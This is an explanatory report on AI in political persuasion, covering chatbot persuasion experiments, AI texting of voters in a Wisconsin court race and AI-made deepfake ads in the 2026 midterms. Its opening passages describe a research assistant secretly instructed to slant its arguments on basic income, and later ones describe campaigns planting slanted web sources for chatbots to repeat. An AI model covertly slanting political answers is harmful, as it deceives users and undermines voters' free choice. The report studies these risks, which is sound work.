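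This is a commercial cost, though perhaps a tolerable one. People in the covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. But they were paid to hold ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have, so it is unknown whether real users would leave over a bias this faint. Exposure would be a greater risk to a company, because a covert slant has to appear in what the chatbot writes, and outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and see when the answers change.

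Users who suspect bias may also be harder to persuade, as Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison report in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a warning has a similar effect. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued against their view on housing policy or on one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short notice explaining that language models can sound confident while presenting one side, and that people can instruct the models to persuade or manipulate.

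The notice cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a range of 37% to 60%. It didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI in general. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect. The true reduction may be larger. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's first answer, so some of the measured change was probably extreme answers drifting back toward the middle, which a warning wouldn't prevent.

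This seems to conflict with Tomaino's finding that people argue back less when they know they are talking to a machine. Both results can be true if people resist because they know the chatbot has a motive, which a label saying only "AI" doesn't reveal. A campaign that had to disclose its chatbot's purpose might therefore get only half the effect that Lin and colleagues measured in the United States with a chatbot they presented as neutral. But Orchinik and Rand warned people immediately before the conversation, and a notice seen once, months earlier, would probably reduce the effect less.

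### How far the result carries over to elections

Several features of the eight-week experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in a presidential race. It tested persuasion on one little-discussed policy, not on a candidate. Politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to basic income, so party loyalty gave people little guidance. The payments and suggested topics also led to conversations that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

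Covert arguments might move votes in a presidential race much less than they moved opinions on basic income. An open conversation moved answers to the yes-or-no question on basic income ten times as far as the pro-Harris chatbot moved stated votes. If covert arguments weakened in the same proportion, their 1-point effect on basic income would shrink to 0.1 points in a presidential race. No experiment has tested whether they would, and the 1-point estimate is itself uncertain.

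Other features held the effect down. The researchers relied only on a deliberately mild instruction. They didn't train the model to persuade, although such training had made models more persuasive in the British experiments. They also didn't steer its web searches on basic income toward sources that supported its arguments, as they had for social media. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the covert arguments began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. The assistant also wasn't designed to befriend participants, so the experiment only partly tests Harari's idea of manufactured intimacy.

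A determined company could push harder on all of these, but most of the changes, such as raising politics more often or arguing at greater length, would expose a covert campaign. The least risky option is to wait until a user asks about an election and then slant the answer. The social media result suggests this could work, so the size of the danger depends on how often people ask.

### How often people bring up elections

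People rarely discuss politics with chatbots outside election season. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later.

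Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 US conversations from late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, the top of the estimated range according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

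The share of conversations about an election understates the share of users who have them, because each user has many conversations. If users had ten conversations a week and nobody asked about an election twice, 0.51% of conversations would be about one user in 20 each week, and 0.01% would be one in 1,000. On the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms, or about one conversation for every two participants.

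The September figures also miss the peak. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share for elections, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported that election-related activity was just over 1% of use in the weeks before that year's presidential vote. The company counted differently in the two years, so how much this use grew is uncertain, and Claude's users aren't typical of all chatbot users.

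Most people who asked Claude about elections in 2026 wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where messages have the most potential to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect people who discuss politics with a chatbot to be the most engaged and so the hardest to persuade, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about two candidates for a county court.

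One voter who did ask was Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes him spending hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. He explained that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates from Trump's Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT declined to tell him how to vote and offered to compare candidates by his own criteria. Other voters told NPR they use chatbots for races with little news coverage or to check viral claims.

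Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, sees a risk that a chatbot will select material that supports what a voter already leans toward, leaving the person "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". A chatbot that did this with every voter would switch few votes between candidates, though it might make some people more certain to vote.

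Candidates can influence these conversations without help from the AI company, because a chatbot that searches the web depends on what people have published there. When Johnson raised immigration, ChatGPT described the record of the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but said it had found less material on the subject from her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. In July 2026 The New York Times reported that politicians were trying to change what chatbots say about them. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, which means writing web pages so that AI systems will find and repeat them.

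Planting slanted sources for a chatbot to use reaches only people who ask it questions, but those people want an answer, and they get the planted claim from an assistant they regard as neutral. Even an obscure campaign could afford to do this. Velez and colleagues say that slanted sources could have a larger effect than the hidden instruction in their study did, but no experiment has measured that effect in an actual election.

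### A chatbot that only informs

If using a chatbot were enough to change votes, a chatbot that took no side would change them too. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested one in an experiment with 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. Each participant learned about one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half read the relevant part of the state's official voter guide online, and the other half asked questions of a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, that drew its answers from the same guide.

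Chatbot users did 18% better than the other group on questions that required reading deep into the guide, and answered them 10% faster. They were about half as likely to be very confident of a wrong answer, and 73% more likely to look up other measures when offered the chance. The two groups did equally well on basic questions. On a quiz a week later, without either tool, the chatbot group did no better than the other.

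Ash and colleagues found no significant effect on whether people said they had voted, and no clear effect on how they voted. The estimates for vote direction are imprecise, so the study could have missed a shift of a few points. The comparison group also read the same facts in another form, which gave the two groups little reason to vote differently. In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics, a chatbot instructed to argue for one side did move opinion on a ballot measure. The contrast suggests that a chatbot's persuasive effect comes mostly from its instructions, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

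## AI that texts with voters: the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The people in the experiments so far had agreed to take part, and most were paid. A campaign has to start conversations with strangers who didn't ask for them. In the United States, campaigns usually do this by text message, and since 2025 several firms have sold software that writes the replies.

### How a texting programme works

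A campaign starts with a list of mobile numbers matched to voter records and chooses which voters to contact. It also gives the vendor the material the AI may use, such as the candidate's biography, policy positions and events. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes this process at Convos, the firm that worked in Wisconsin. For the short opening text that follows, Convos tells clients to introduce the assistant in a sentence and then ask a question, because a question invites an answer, unlike a block of text with a link.

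Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes and sends the first message. The AI takes over when somebody answers. Tom Carroll, Convos's chief executive, says it replies within 30 seconds, in any language.

In *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, a Campaigns & Elections article that also promotes his product, Carroll argues that handling replies is the hard part. Voters may ask for a polling place address, dispute a policy, or ask the campaign to stop without using the standard keyword. Federal law on unwanted calls and texts makes missing a request to stop expensive. According to Tech Talks Daily (2026), a podcast that interviewed Carroll, the Convos software sorts replies by sentiment and by which candidate the voter seems to favour, and moves urgent ones to the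 front. So staff choose the list, the opening message and the source material, then handle the replies the software flags.

In June 2026 two firms, aKillion and Subtext, launched IONCandidate, which answers texts in the candidate's voice. Subtext (2026) advertises it as "requiring no staff training or manual oversight", although Mitchell (2026) reports in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* that it forwards more sensitive messages. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs texting for progressive groups, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits. He said people can lead a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things", and that this is worse when the chatbot speaks as the candidate.

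### The Wisconsin programme

On 7 April 2026 Wisconsin elected Chris Taylor, an appeals court judge and former Democratic legislator, to its Supreme Court over Maria Lazar, a conservative judge. The race is officially non-partisan, so the ballot carried no party labels. Defend Our Courts, a political committee aligned with the Democrats, had hired Convos to text voters on Taylor's behalf. The committee had raised $5 million the year before to support three justices in Pennsylvania, all of whom won.

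Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives the fullest account. Joe Bachman, a co-founder of Defend Our Courts, had the idea for the chatbot when he saw that most residents were still undecided less than two months before the vote. The group targeted voters it had identified as undecided. One opening text described the sender as "a virtual assistant" and included the question "Got any questions about (Chris Taylor's) record and why it matters?" Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control what outside groups did.

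Carroll told the station that Convos differs from ChatGPT and Gemini, which use large language models to create new content, because it relies only on data from Defend Our Courts. That limits where its facts come from, but the software still has to compose answers to questions nobody anticipated, almost certainly with a language model. Restricting the sources should reduce false statements, but it also leaves the chatbot with fewer facts to offer, and in the British experiments the chatbots that offered more facts persuaded people more.

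Defend Our Courts and Convos put the programme at about 1.17 million voters texted, 21,316 conversations and a cost of about $84,000. These are the organisers' own counts. They agree with Wisconsin Public Radio on the number of people texted, which the station gives as more than 1.1 million, but the station reports that only "over 10,000" responded. The two counts imply rather different programmes:

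| | Organisers' total | Count reported by the station |
|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | about 1.17 million | more than 1.1 million |
| Conversations or responses | 21,316 | more than 10,000 |
| Take-up | 1.8% | about 0.9% |
| Cost per person texted | 7 cents | about 7 cents |
| Cost per conversation | about $4 | up to $8.40 |

"Over 10,000" is strictly consistent with 21,316, but few people would round it that way. The lower count may be an early one, since KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports more than 10,000 conversations "in less than three weeks". It may also leave out people who wrote back only to say stop. The station says 10,000 people "responded", while KSL counts 10,000 "conversations", and neither report defines a conversation. The larger total could therefore include anyone who sent a single word. The remaining calculations still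 use 21,316 because it is the figure most favourable to the programme.

### How many votes the conversations could have moved

If all 21,316 conversations had worked as well as those in the most successful American experiment with a candidate, in which a pro-Harris chatbot won over about one in 24 people who weren't already planning to vote for her, Taylor would have gained just under 900 votes.

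The real number of votes won through conversation was probably lower. The participants in that experiment finished a full conversation, but a text exchange can end after one question about polling hours. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, another firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that 10–20% of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts. If that held in Wisconsin, between 2,100 and 4,300 people exchanged that many texts. At one vote per 24 people, those conversations would have won 90 to 180 votes.

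One reason to raise the estimate is that few voters knew the candidates. In the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) of 11–18 March, 53% of registered voters hadn't decided, and messages generally have more effect in such races than in presidential ones. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved about 10% of people who had planned to vote for the other side. At that rate, the Wisconsin conversations would have brought Taylor about 2,100 votes.

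Many of the undecided voters in that poll, though, had evidently not yet looked at the race and would vote with their party once they did. The poll found 59% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats undecided, and the partisans who had chosen overwhelmingly backed their own side's candidate. A chatbot that reminded one of these undecided Republicans of the election could have added a vote against Taylor.

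Many of the 98% who never answered will have seen the opening text, which named Taylor. If it won over just one in 1,000 of those 1.15 million people, it brought in 1,150 votes, more than the main estimate for the conversations. Nobody knows whether it did, but any such votes would have come from a static message that a campaign could have sent without AI.

Taylor won by about 20 points, or 200,000 votes in an election with a million voters. Even if every conversation had switched a voter from Lazar to Taylor, the margin would have moved by less than 43,000 votes, so the conversations could not have produced that lead. Some races for the court are closer. In 2019 Brian Hagedorn won a seat by about 6,000 votes out of 1.2 million. An extra 900 votes would not have changed that result, but the optimistic estimate of 2,100 would have closed about two-thirds of the gap if all of those votes had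 come from the rival.

### Why Taylor's win is not evidence that the texts worked

According to KSL, Convos trained its software on Taylor's record to help get her "across the finish line". She was well ahead before most of the texting could have happened. The Marquette Law School Poll had her ahead 22% to 15% among likely voters in February and 23% to 17% among registered voters in March. The Badger Project (2026), a Wisconsin news site, reported that she had raised nearly $5.6 million to Lazar's roughly $900,000. The $84,000 programme cost about 1.5% of what her own campaign raised.

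Her opponents also largely sat the race out. In 2025 candidates and outside groups spent a record $144.5 million on a seat on the same court, with Elon Musk among the large donors, but outside spending fell dramatically in 2026, according to Vorpahl and Howell (2026) in a report for True North Research, a group critical of the court's conservatives. Democrats were also more enthusiastic about voting, at 51% of registered Democrats compared with 32% of Republicans in polling cited by Good Morning America (2026). Any of these factors could explain a large win, and together they make one likely even without a chatbot.

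Defend Our Courts did not leave a random group of the 1.17 million people untexted, so the effect of its texts can't be separated from other influences on the election. Comparing people who answered with people who didn't doesn't solve this, because people who answer a political text three weeks before a judicial election are unusually interested in it and would have voted at a higher rate anyway.

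Researchers had already run this kind of trial in Wisconsin in 2019, when they randomly chose which voters would get a much simpler chatbot and measured turnout from voter records. Those records don't show how people voted, so this kind of trial can detect whether a chatbot brings supporters to the polls, but not whether it changes the minds of people who would have voted anyway.

Even with a trial like that, the Wisconsin programme's effect might have been too small to measure. If the group had texted a random half of its list, 585,000 people, and left the other half alone, chance alone could have produced a turnout difference of up to about 0.2 points between the halves, assuming turnout of around 40%. The American participants reported that they were 2.5 points more likely to vote after a chatbot argued for the candidate they already supported. If each conversation in Wisconsin had the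 same effect, and 1.8% of people conversed, turnout among everyone texted would have risen by only 0.05 points. A conversation would have to raise a person's chance of voting by something like ten points for the trial to detect it. The trial could still have been worth running, because it would have put an upper limit on the effect of the whole programme, including the opening text.

### What other vendors report

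Outside Wisconsin, most of the available numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Santalucia told NPR in July 2026 that 5–10% of people respond to Vector Political's texts, three to five times the Wisconsin rate. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Both figures can be right if each person received several texts, or if most responses are too short for the firm to count as conversations. The 1% figure is the relevant one for estimating how many votes a programme might move, and it is close to the range for Wisconsin.

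Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in late October that a growing number of campaigns were using such tools. Among them was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. He said using the tool was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Candidates with little money and no realistic chance of winning through conventional campaigning have the most to gain from an AI tool that costs a few cents per voter, and the least to lose if it goes wrong.

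Response rates may well fall as more campaigns use AI to text voters. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that political texts, sometimes up to five a day, make her feel "super, super annoyed". "You really can't tell who they're coming from," she said. Apple has added filters that can move such texts out of the main inbox. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital tools, thinks AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate", though she says texting may still help turnout.

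Vendors also promote the texts as a way to learn about voters. Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often, and each reply shows whether a voter is a supporter, an opponent or undecided. This information could be worth more than the persuasion, since a seven-cent text is a cheap way to look for the kind of persuadable voters Working America focused its canvassing on. No vendor has published a test of whether campaigns that use the replies this way win more votes.

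AI has also made phone calls for campaigns. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using "Ashley", an AI caller from the start-up Civox that could hold a conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley had made thousands of calls and that its developers called the campaign the first in the world to use such a tool. When the Associated Press tried it, Ashley answered accurately about the candidate's positions but gave false information once the conversation went off topic (Swenson, *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*). Daniels lost the primary the following spring, but her loss is poor evidence of Ashley's effect, just as Taylor's win is poor evidence of the texts' effect. Soon after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's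 prior consent, which probably helps explain why the business has grown around texting.

### What voters think of being contacted by an AI

Santalucia told NPR that his clients prefer not to go public, partly because it is "very muddy" how voters will judge the tool. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how people judge such outreach, surveying 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a short description of a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to them and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the idea on seven-point scales.

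| Change in average rating | AI instead of a person: US | UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to one's freedom to choose | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid campaign contact in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
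| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the two AI figures and the American persuasion figure in the first row. The drop in acceptability and the harm to the organisation's reputation are each about 0.4 standard deviations, a sizeable effect for changing one detail in a short text. People who saw AI as risky reacted more strongly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the two penalties to reinforce each other, making the AI penalty largest when the AI openly set out to persuade. They found no sign of that, and in Britain the AI penalty was smaller on several measures when the aim was persuasion, perhaps because people already strongly disliked the idea of being persuaded.

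Being contacted by an AI made no difference to whether people said they would take part. This fits a remark in Campaigns & Elections by Andrew Missey, Convos's other co-founder, that some recipients are more inclined to reply when they know they are texting with an AI. But stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. Americans' stated willingness averaged 3.6 on the seven-point scale, near the middle, while fewer than two in 100 people in Wisconsin replied to a real text.

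The experiment's participants only imagined being contacted, always by a campaign on the other side of an issue they cared about. Undecided voters in a judicial race may mind such contact less, and so may a candidate's own supporters. The experiment also didn't measure votes. But campaigns will have trouble avoiding any penalty that exists, because California and North Dakota require them to tell recipients in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon require disclosure too.

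If the estimate of 900 votes is right, the Wisconsin programme gained one vote for every 1,300 people it texted. That gain would have disappeared if the opening message annoyed just one in 1,300 recipients enough to lose Taylor a vote.

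## AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

In the midterm elections of November 2026, American campaigns paid to show AI-made advertisements on a large scale for the first time. A television commercial can reach viewers without a reply, whereas about 98 of every 100 Wisconsin voters who got a text from the AI assistant ignored it. A large budget also gives an AI-made advertisement the reach that the secret fakes of 2023 and 2024 lacked. Most of the campaigns that bought these advertisements were Republican, and Republicans then lost races up and down the ballot.

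### The Wesleyan count

Most of the published figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. It found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. In its first count for the midterms, published on 28 May 2026, it found $19.7 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). That count covered 33 advertisements, 20 of which had first run since the beginning of April.

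The list grew to 164 advertisements in the Wesleyan Media Project's 4 September update (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that it had reached 220 by 11 October. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final total, credited to Loreben Tuquero of the journalism institute Poynter.

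| Count | Advertisements | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

The final figure probably continues Wesleyan's count, though Deck does not name the organisation behind it. He puts the figure at more than 3,000 times the 2024 spending, which fits Wesleyan's baseline of under $50,000. If it is the same count, spending on these advertisements averaged about $1.5 million a day from early September to 11 October and about $2.2 million a day from then until the election.

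The project's staff found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and watching for AI visuals and deepfakes in the commercials they were already tracking. They had to confirm that an advertisement used AI before adding it to the list. AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising, supplied the estimated spending on each one.

This method misses many of the less obvious uses of AI, because no federal rule requires a label and an AI-made crowd or street scene may look like ordinary stock footage. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said the team catches obvious deepfakes, such as a commercial in the Maine governor's race that showed Barack Obama patting a Republican on the back as he held a pile of cash. As video tools improve, more of their output will be hard to spot, so the later counts may have missed a larger share than the early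 ones.

The dollar totals can also overstate the use of AI, because an advertisement counts in full even if AI supplied only one shot. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported uses ranging from replacing stock footage of a handshake to imitating a candidate. The totals include only what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, not what they paid to make them. By 11 October the average was a little over $600,000 per advertisement. If a conventional shoot would have cost $50,000, avoiding it saved the sponsor about 8% of that average.

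Lower production costs are a weak explanation for what AI did in expensive races. They matter more to candidates who couldn't otherwise afford a commercial. Brady Smith, a national Republican operative quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), said that local groups and candidates for lower offices were using the technology because it was so cheap. Their advertisements would add little to spending totals, but voters know least about the candidates in these races.

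Advertisers spent a record $12.06 billion on political advertising in the 2025–26 elections, more than in any presidential cycle, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). AI-made advertisements account for 1.6% of that. The Wesleyan researchers track a smaller total, which passed $7 billion in late October, and the AI share of that is still under 3%. For AI to have been used in a tenth of all political advertising by value, spending on advertisements that used it would have to be more than six times the final count. It could be that high if every synthetic background and voice-over is included, but most of those uses would change a commercial very little.

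### Who paid, and who labelled

Republican sponsors accounted for an even larger share of the spending than of the advertisements, at 83% of spending in the September count and 88% in October. Those shares imply that they paid for about $54 million of the $57 million added between the two counts.

Travis Ridout, a political scientist at Washington State University and another of the project's directors, told Fortune that the gap comes from the parties' attitudes to the technology. Campaigns are slow to adopt new tools because they worry about how their supporters will react, and Republican leaders, above all Donald Trump, have championed AI. Republican operatives said in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that they used AI because it made advertisements cheaper and easier to produce. Even Republican voters are lukewarm about AI. In polling cited by FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads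 are becoming more common* (2026), 22% of them thought it was mostly good and 27% mostly bad.

Democrats mostly avoided AI-made advertisements and campaigned against them. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes The Washington Post as reporting that they presented the advertisements as typical of a party that doesn't care about the truth. Polls gave them some reason to think this would work. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. In addition, 84% objected to an AI voice that imitates the campaign's own candidate, even though this doesn't deceive anyone about the candidate's views.

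The researchers' search method may explain some of the measured partisan gap. Checking news reports and watching for deepfakes will turn up attack videos with fabricated speech by an opponent much more easily than ads with a cloned narrator or a cleaned-up background. If Democratic consultants used AI mainly for narration and editing, they would be underrepresented. However, closing a seven-to-one gap would take a great deal of undetected Democratic use.

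The share of advertisements with a disclaimer fell from 48% in May to 27% in October, but this fall needs the same caution. In May the team had only just begun checking commercials itself, so its list relied on news reports and a search for disclaimers, which finds only labelled advertisements. As the staff's own checking added unlabelled ones, the percentage would have dropped even if sponsors had behaved the same way all year. The October figure is therefore the better guide, though the true share was probably lower still, because unlabelled advertisements are the easiest to miss. In September, advertisements with a disclaimer accounted for only 22% of spending on AI-made advertisements.

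### The Texas Senate race

AI-made attacks drew the most attention in the US Senate race in Texas. The Democratic candidate was James Talarico, a state legislator and Presbyterian seminarian. His Republican opponent was Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, who had beaten the sitting senator, John Cornyn, in a primary runoff on 26 May.

In the spring the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, released an 85-second deepfake of a realistic Talarico reading his old social media posts to the camera. In October 2025 the committee had made a similar video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying on camera a remark he had given to a print reporter. Both videos faked the delivery of words that were largely the target's own.

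Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, ridiculed Talarico in an online advertisement that showed an AI version of him dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* and singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that people viewed it millions of times. Hardly anyone can have believed that he had recorded it. Paxton's own campaign then posted a video of an AI Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech on God and gender. This video also had a real basis, since Talarico had told the Texas House in 2021 that God is non-binary.

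That real remark makes AI's contribution hard to isolate. An ordinary attack advertisement could have shown the 2021 footage or printed the old posts on screen, and Republican groups had good reason to run one with or without AI. AI made the attack more vivid and added sentences he never spoke.

Talarico replied that he had tried to ban deepfakes as a legislator "because they are misleading", and that the makers were "lying about a candidate in this race". The reply fit the Democrats' wider message about government ethics. According to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), federal advertising in the 2026 general election dealt with ethics more than in any of the previous eight election cycles, and pro-Democratic advertisements raised it far more often than pro-Republican ones. Paxton was an easy target on this issue because he had faced legal and ethical questions for decades, including an indictment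 for securities fraud that didn't lead to a conviction.

The advertising advantage shifted from Talarico to Paxton during the campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that from the runoff to early September, Talarico and his allies spent nearly $30 million on advertising, while pro-Paxton groups spent less than $3 million. Republican leaders in the Senate had been asking Trump's political team for help, and his fund, MAGA Inc., then put in $10 million. After Labor Day the race drew over $112 million of advertising in less than three weeks, 82.5% of it from outside groups. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) records another $96 million from 28 September to 11 October, of which 27% favoured the Democrat. The project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts the total for the following two weeks at $89 million, of which 33% favoured the Democrat.

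If the rest of that money favoured Paxton, his side outspent Talarico's by more than two to one in those four weeks. The gap in what viewers saw was smaller, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rates near an election, while outside groups pay market rates. Talarico's campaign spent $16.6 million in early October, and Paxton's spent $0.7 million. Ridout noted that Republicans nationally also paid more per advertisement because they relied on outside groups.

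Advertisers spent close to $300 million in total on this race in under seven weeks, well over the $187 million counted for AI-made advertisements nationwide over the whole campaign. Any Texan who saw the deepfakes on television that autumn saw them among a great many other commercials.

Talarico won. No Democrat had won a Senate election in Texas since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988.

### The verdict that the advertisements didn't sway voters

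Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the advertisements' effect on the election was yet to be seen. By the end of November, NPR had published a post-mortem headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), which described Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had plenty left to try. People who chose or sold these advertisements would prefer that explanation to the conclusion that the money was wasted, but it could be right.

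An election result is not enough evidence for the headline's claim. Most of the AI-made advertisements were Republican, and Republicans had most of the bad results on election night, so the two would be correlated whether the advertisements helped, hurt or did nothing. The same reasoning would count against advertising in general, because Republicans outspent Democrats on advertisements in 2026, for the first time in over a decade, and lost.

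The party's losses had causes that affected every state, including those where nobody ran an AI-made advertisement. The president's party nearly always loses ground in a midterm. In a bad enough year, the party could gain a full percentage point from an advertisement and still lose the race.

Comparing races with many AI-made advertisements to races with few wouldn't show whether the advertisements changed results, because sponsors chose where to spend. Paxton got his $10 million from MAGA Inc. after party leaders asked for help, so the money went to a struggling candidate. In other races Republican spending dropped, and in late October 93% of the spending in the Georgia Senate race and 84% in North Carolina was pro-Democratic. Groups add or withdraw money in response to polls, and an analyst who ignored this could wrongly conclude that advertisements cause defeats.

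Talarico's side outspent Paxton's ten to one over the summer, when voters were forming their first impressions of Talarico, and he used the deepfakes in his reply. The result reflects the attacks and this response together, so it doesn't show how much, if anything, the attacks alone gained Paxton.

The formula for converting persuasion into votes gives an idea of how large the hidden effect could be. Suppose eight million people vote, roughly as many as in the state's 2018 Senate race, and half of them watch an AI-made attack that works as well as the average television advertisement of 2016, which moved the intended vote by about 0.7 points. That would switch 28,000 votes. If all of them came from the opponent, the margin would move by 56,000 votes, or 0.7 points. If only a fifth of the effect lasted until election day, the margin would move by about 11,000 votes, or 0.14 points. Either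 shift could decide a very close race, but neither could be detected in the result, because polls miss by several points and no forecast is precise enough to compare the result with.

Even those figures overstate AI's effect, because the sponsor would have run another commercial in the same slot, and that commercial would have moved votes too. AI's effect is the difference between the two commercials' effects, which could be negative if viewers resented the fake.

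Ridout himself worries less about who wins a given race than about other harms. He told Fortune that voters may absorb a false claim from an advertisement even when they recognise it as AI, that candidates may spend their time rebutting made-up claims, and that some voters will decide "I'm not going to believe anything". An experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) supports the last of these concerns. They showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions fooled few people but left more of them unsure whether the clip was true, and those who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less. General distrust doesn't obviously help either candidate in a two-candidate race, except perhaps one who wants to deny a real scandal.

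### What randomised tests show

Experiments can separate an advertisement's effect from other influences in the year it ran. Messages written by language models have persuaded readers about as well as human-written ones, so the comparison between AI and human work is fairly settled for text.

Video is less well studied, but the tone and timing of conventional commercials made little difference in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments, and there is no obvious reason why the method of production should matter more. AI's possible advantage is that it can show events that never happened, such as an opponent condemning himself.

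In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether deepfake video misleads people more than the same false story in audio or text. They invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren and showed them to 5,750 Americans in a mock news feed, as a deepfake video, fake audio or a written headline. More than 40% of those who saw the video believed the scandal was real, but the audio and the headline convinced about as many. The video also did not make people feel any worse about Warren than the other versions did.

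That study is the closest match to what happened in Texas, and it suggests that a conventional commercial making the same false claims would have helped Paxton as much. The comparison is limited because Warren was already famous and most participants had a settled view of her, whereas many Texans were learning about Talarico for the first time. Deepfakes have also improved a great deal since the study, although better images can't do much for a fake that people already believe as readily as a headline.

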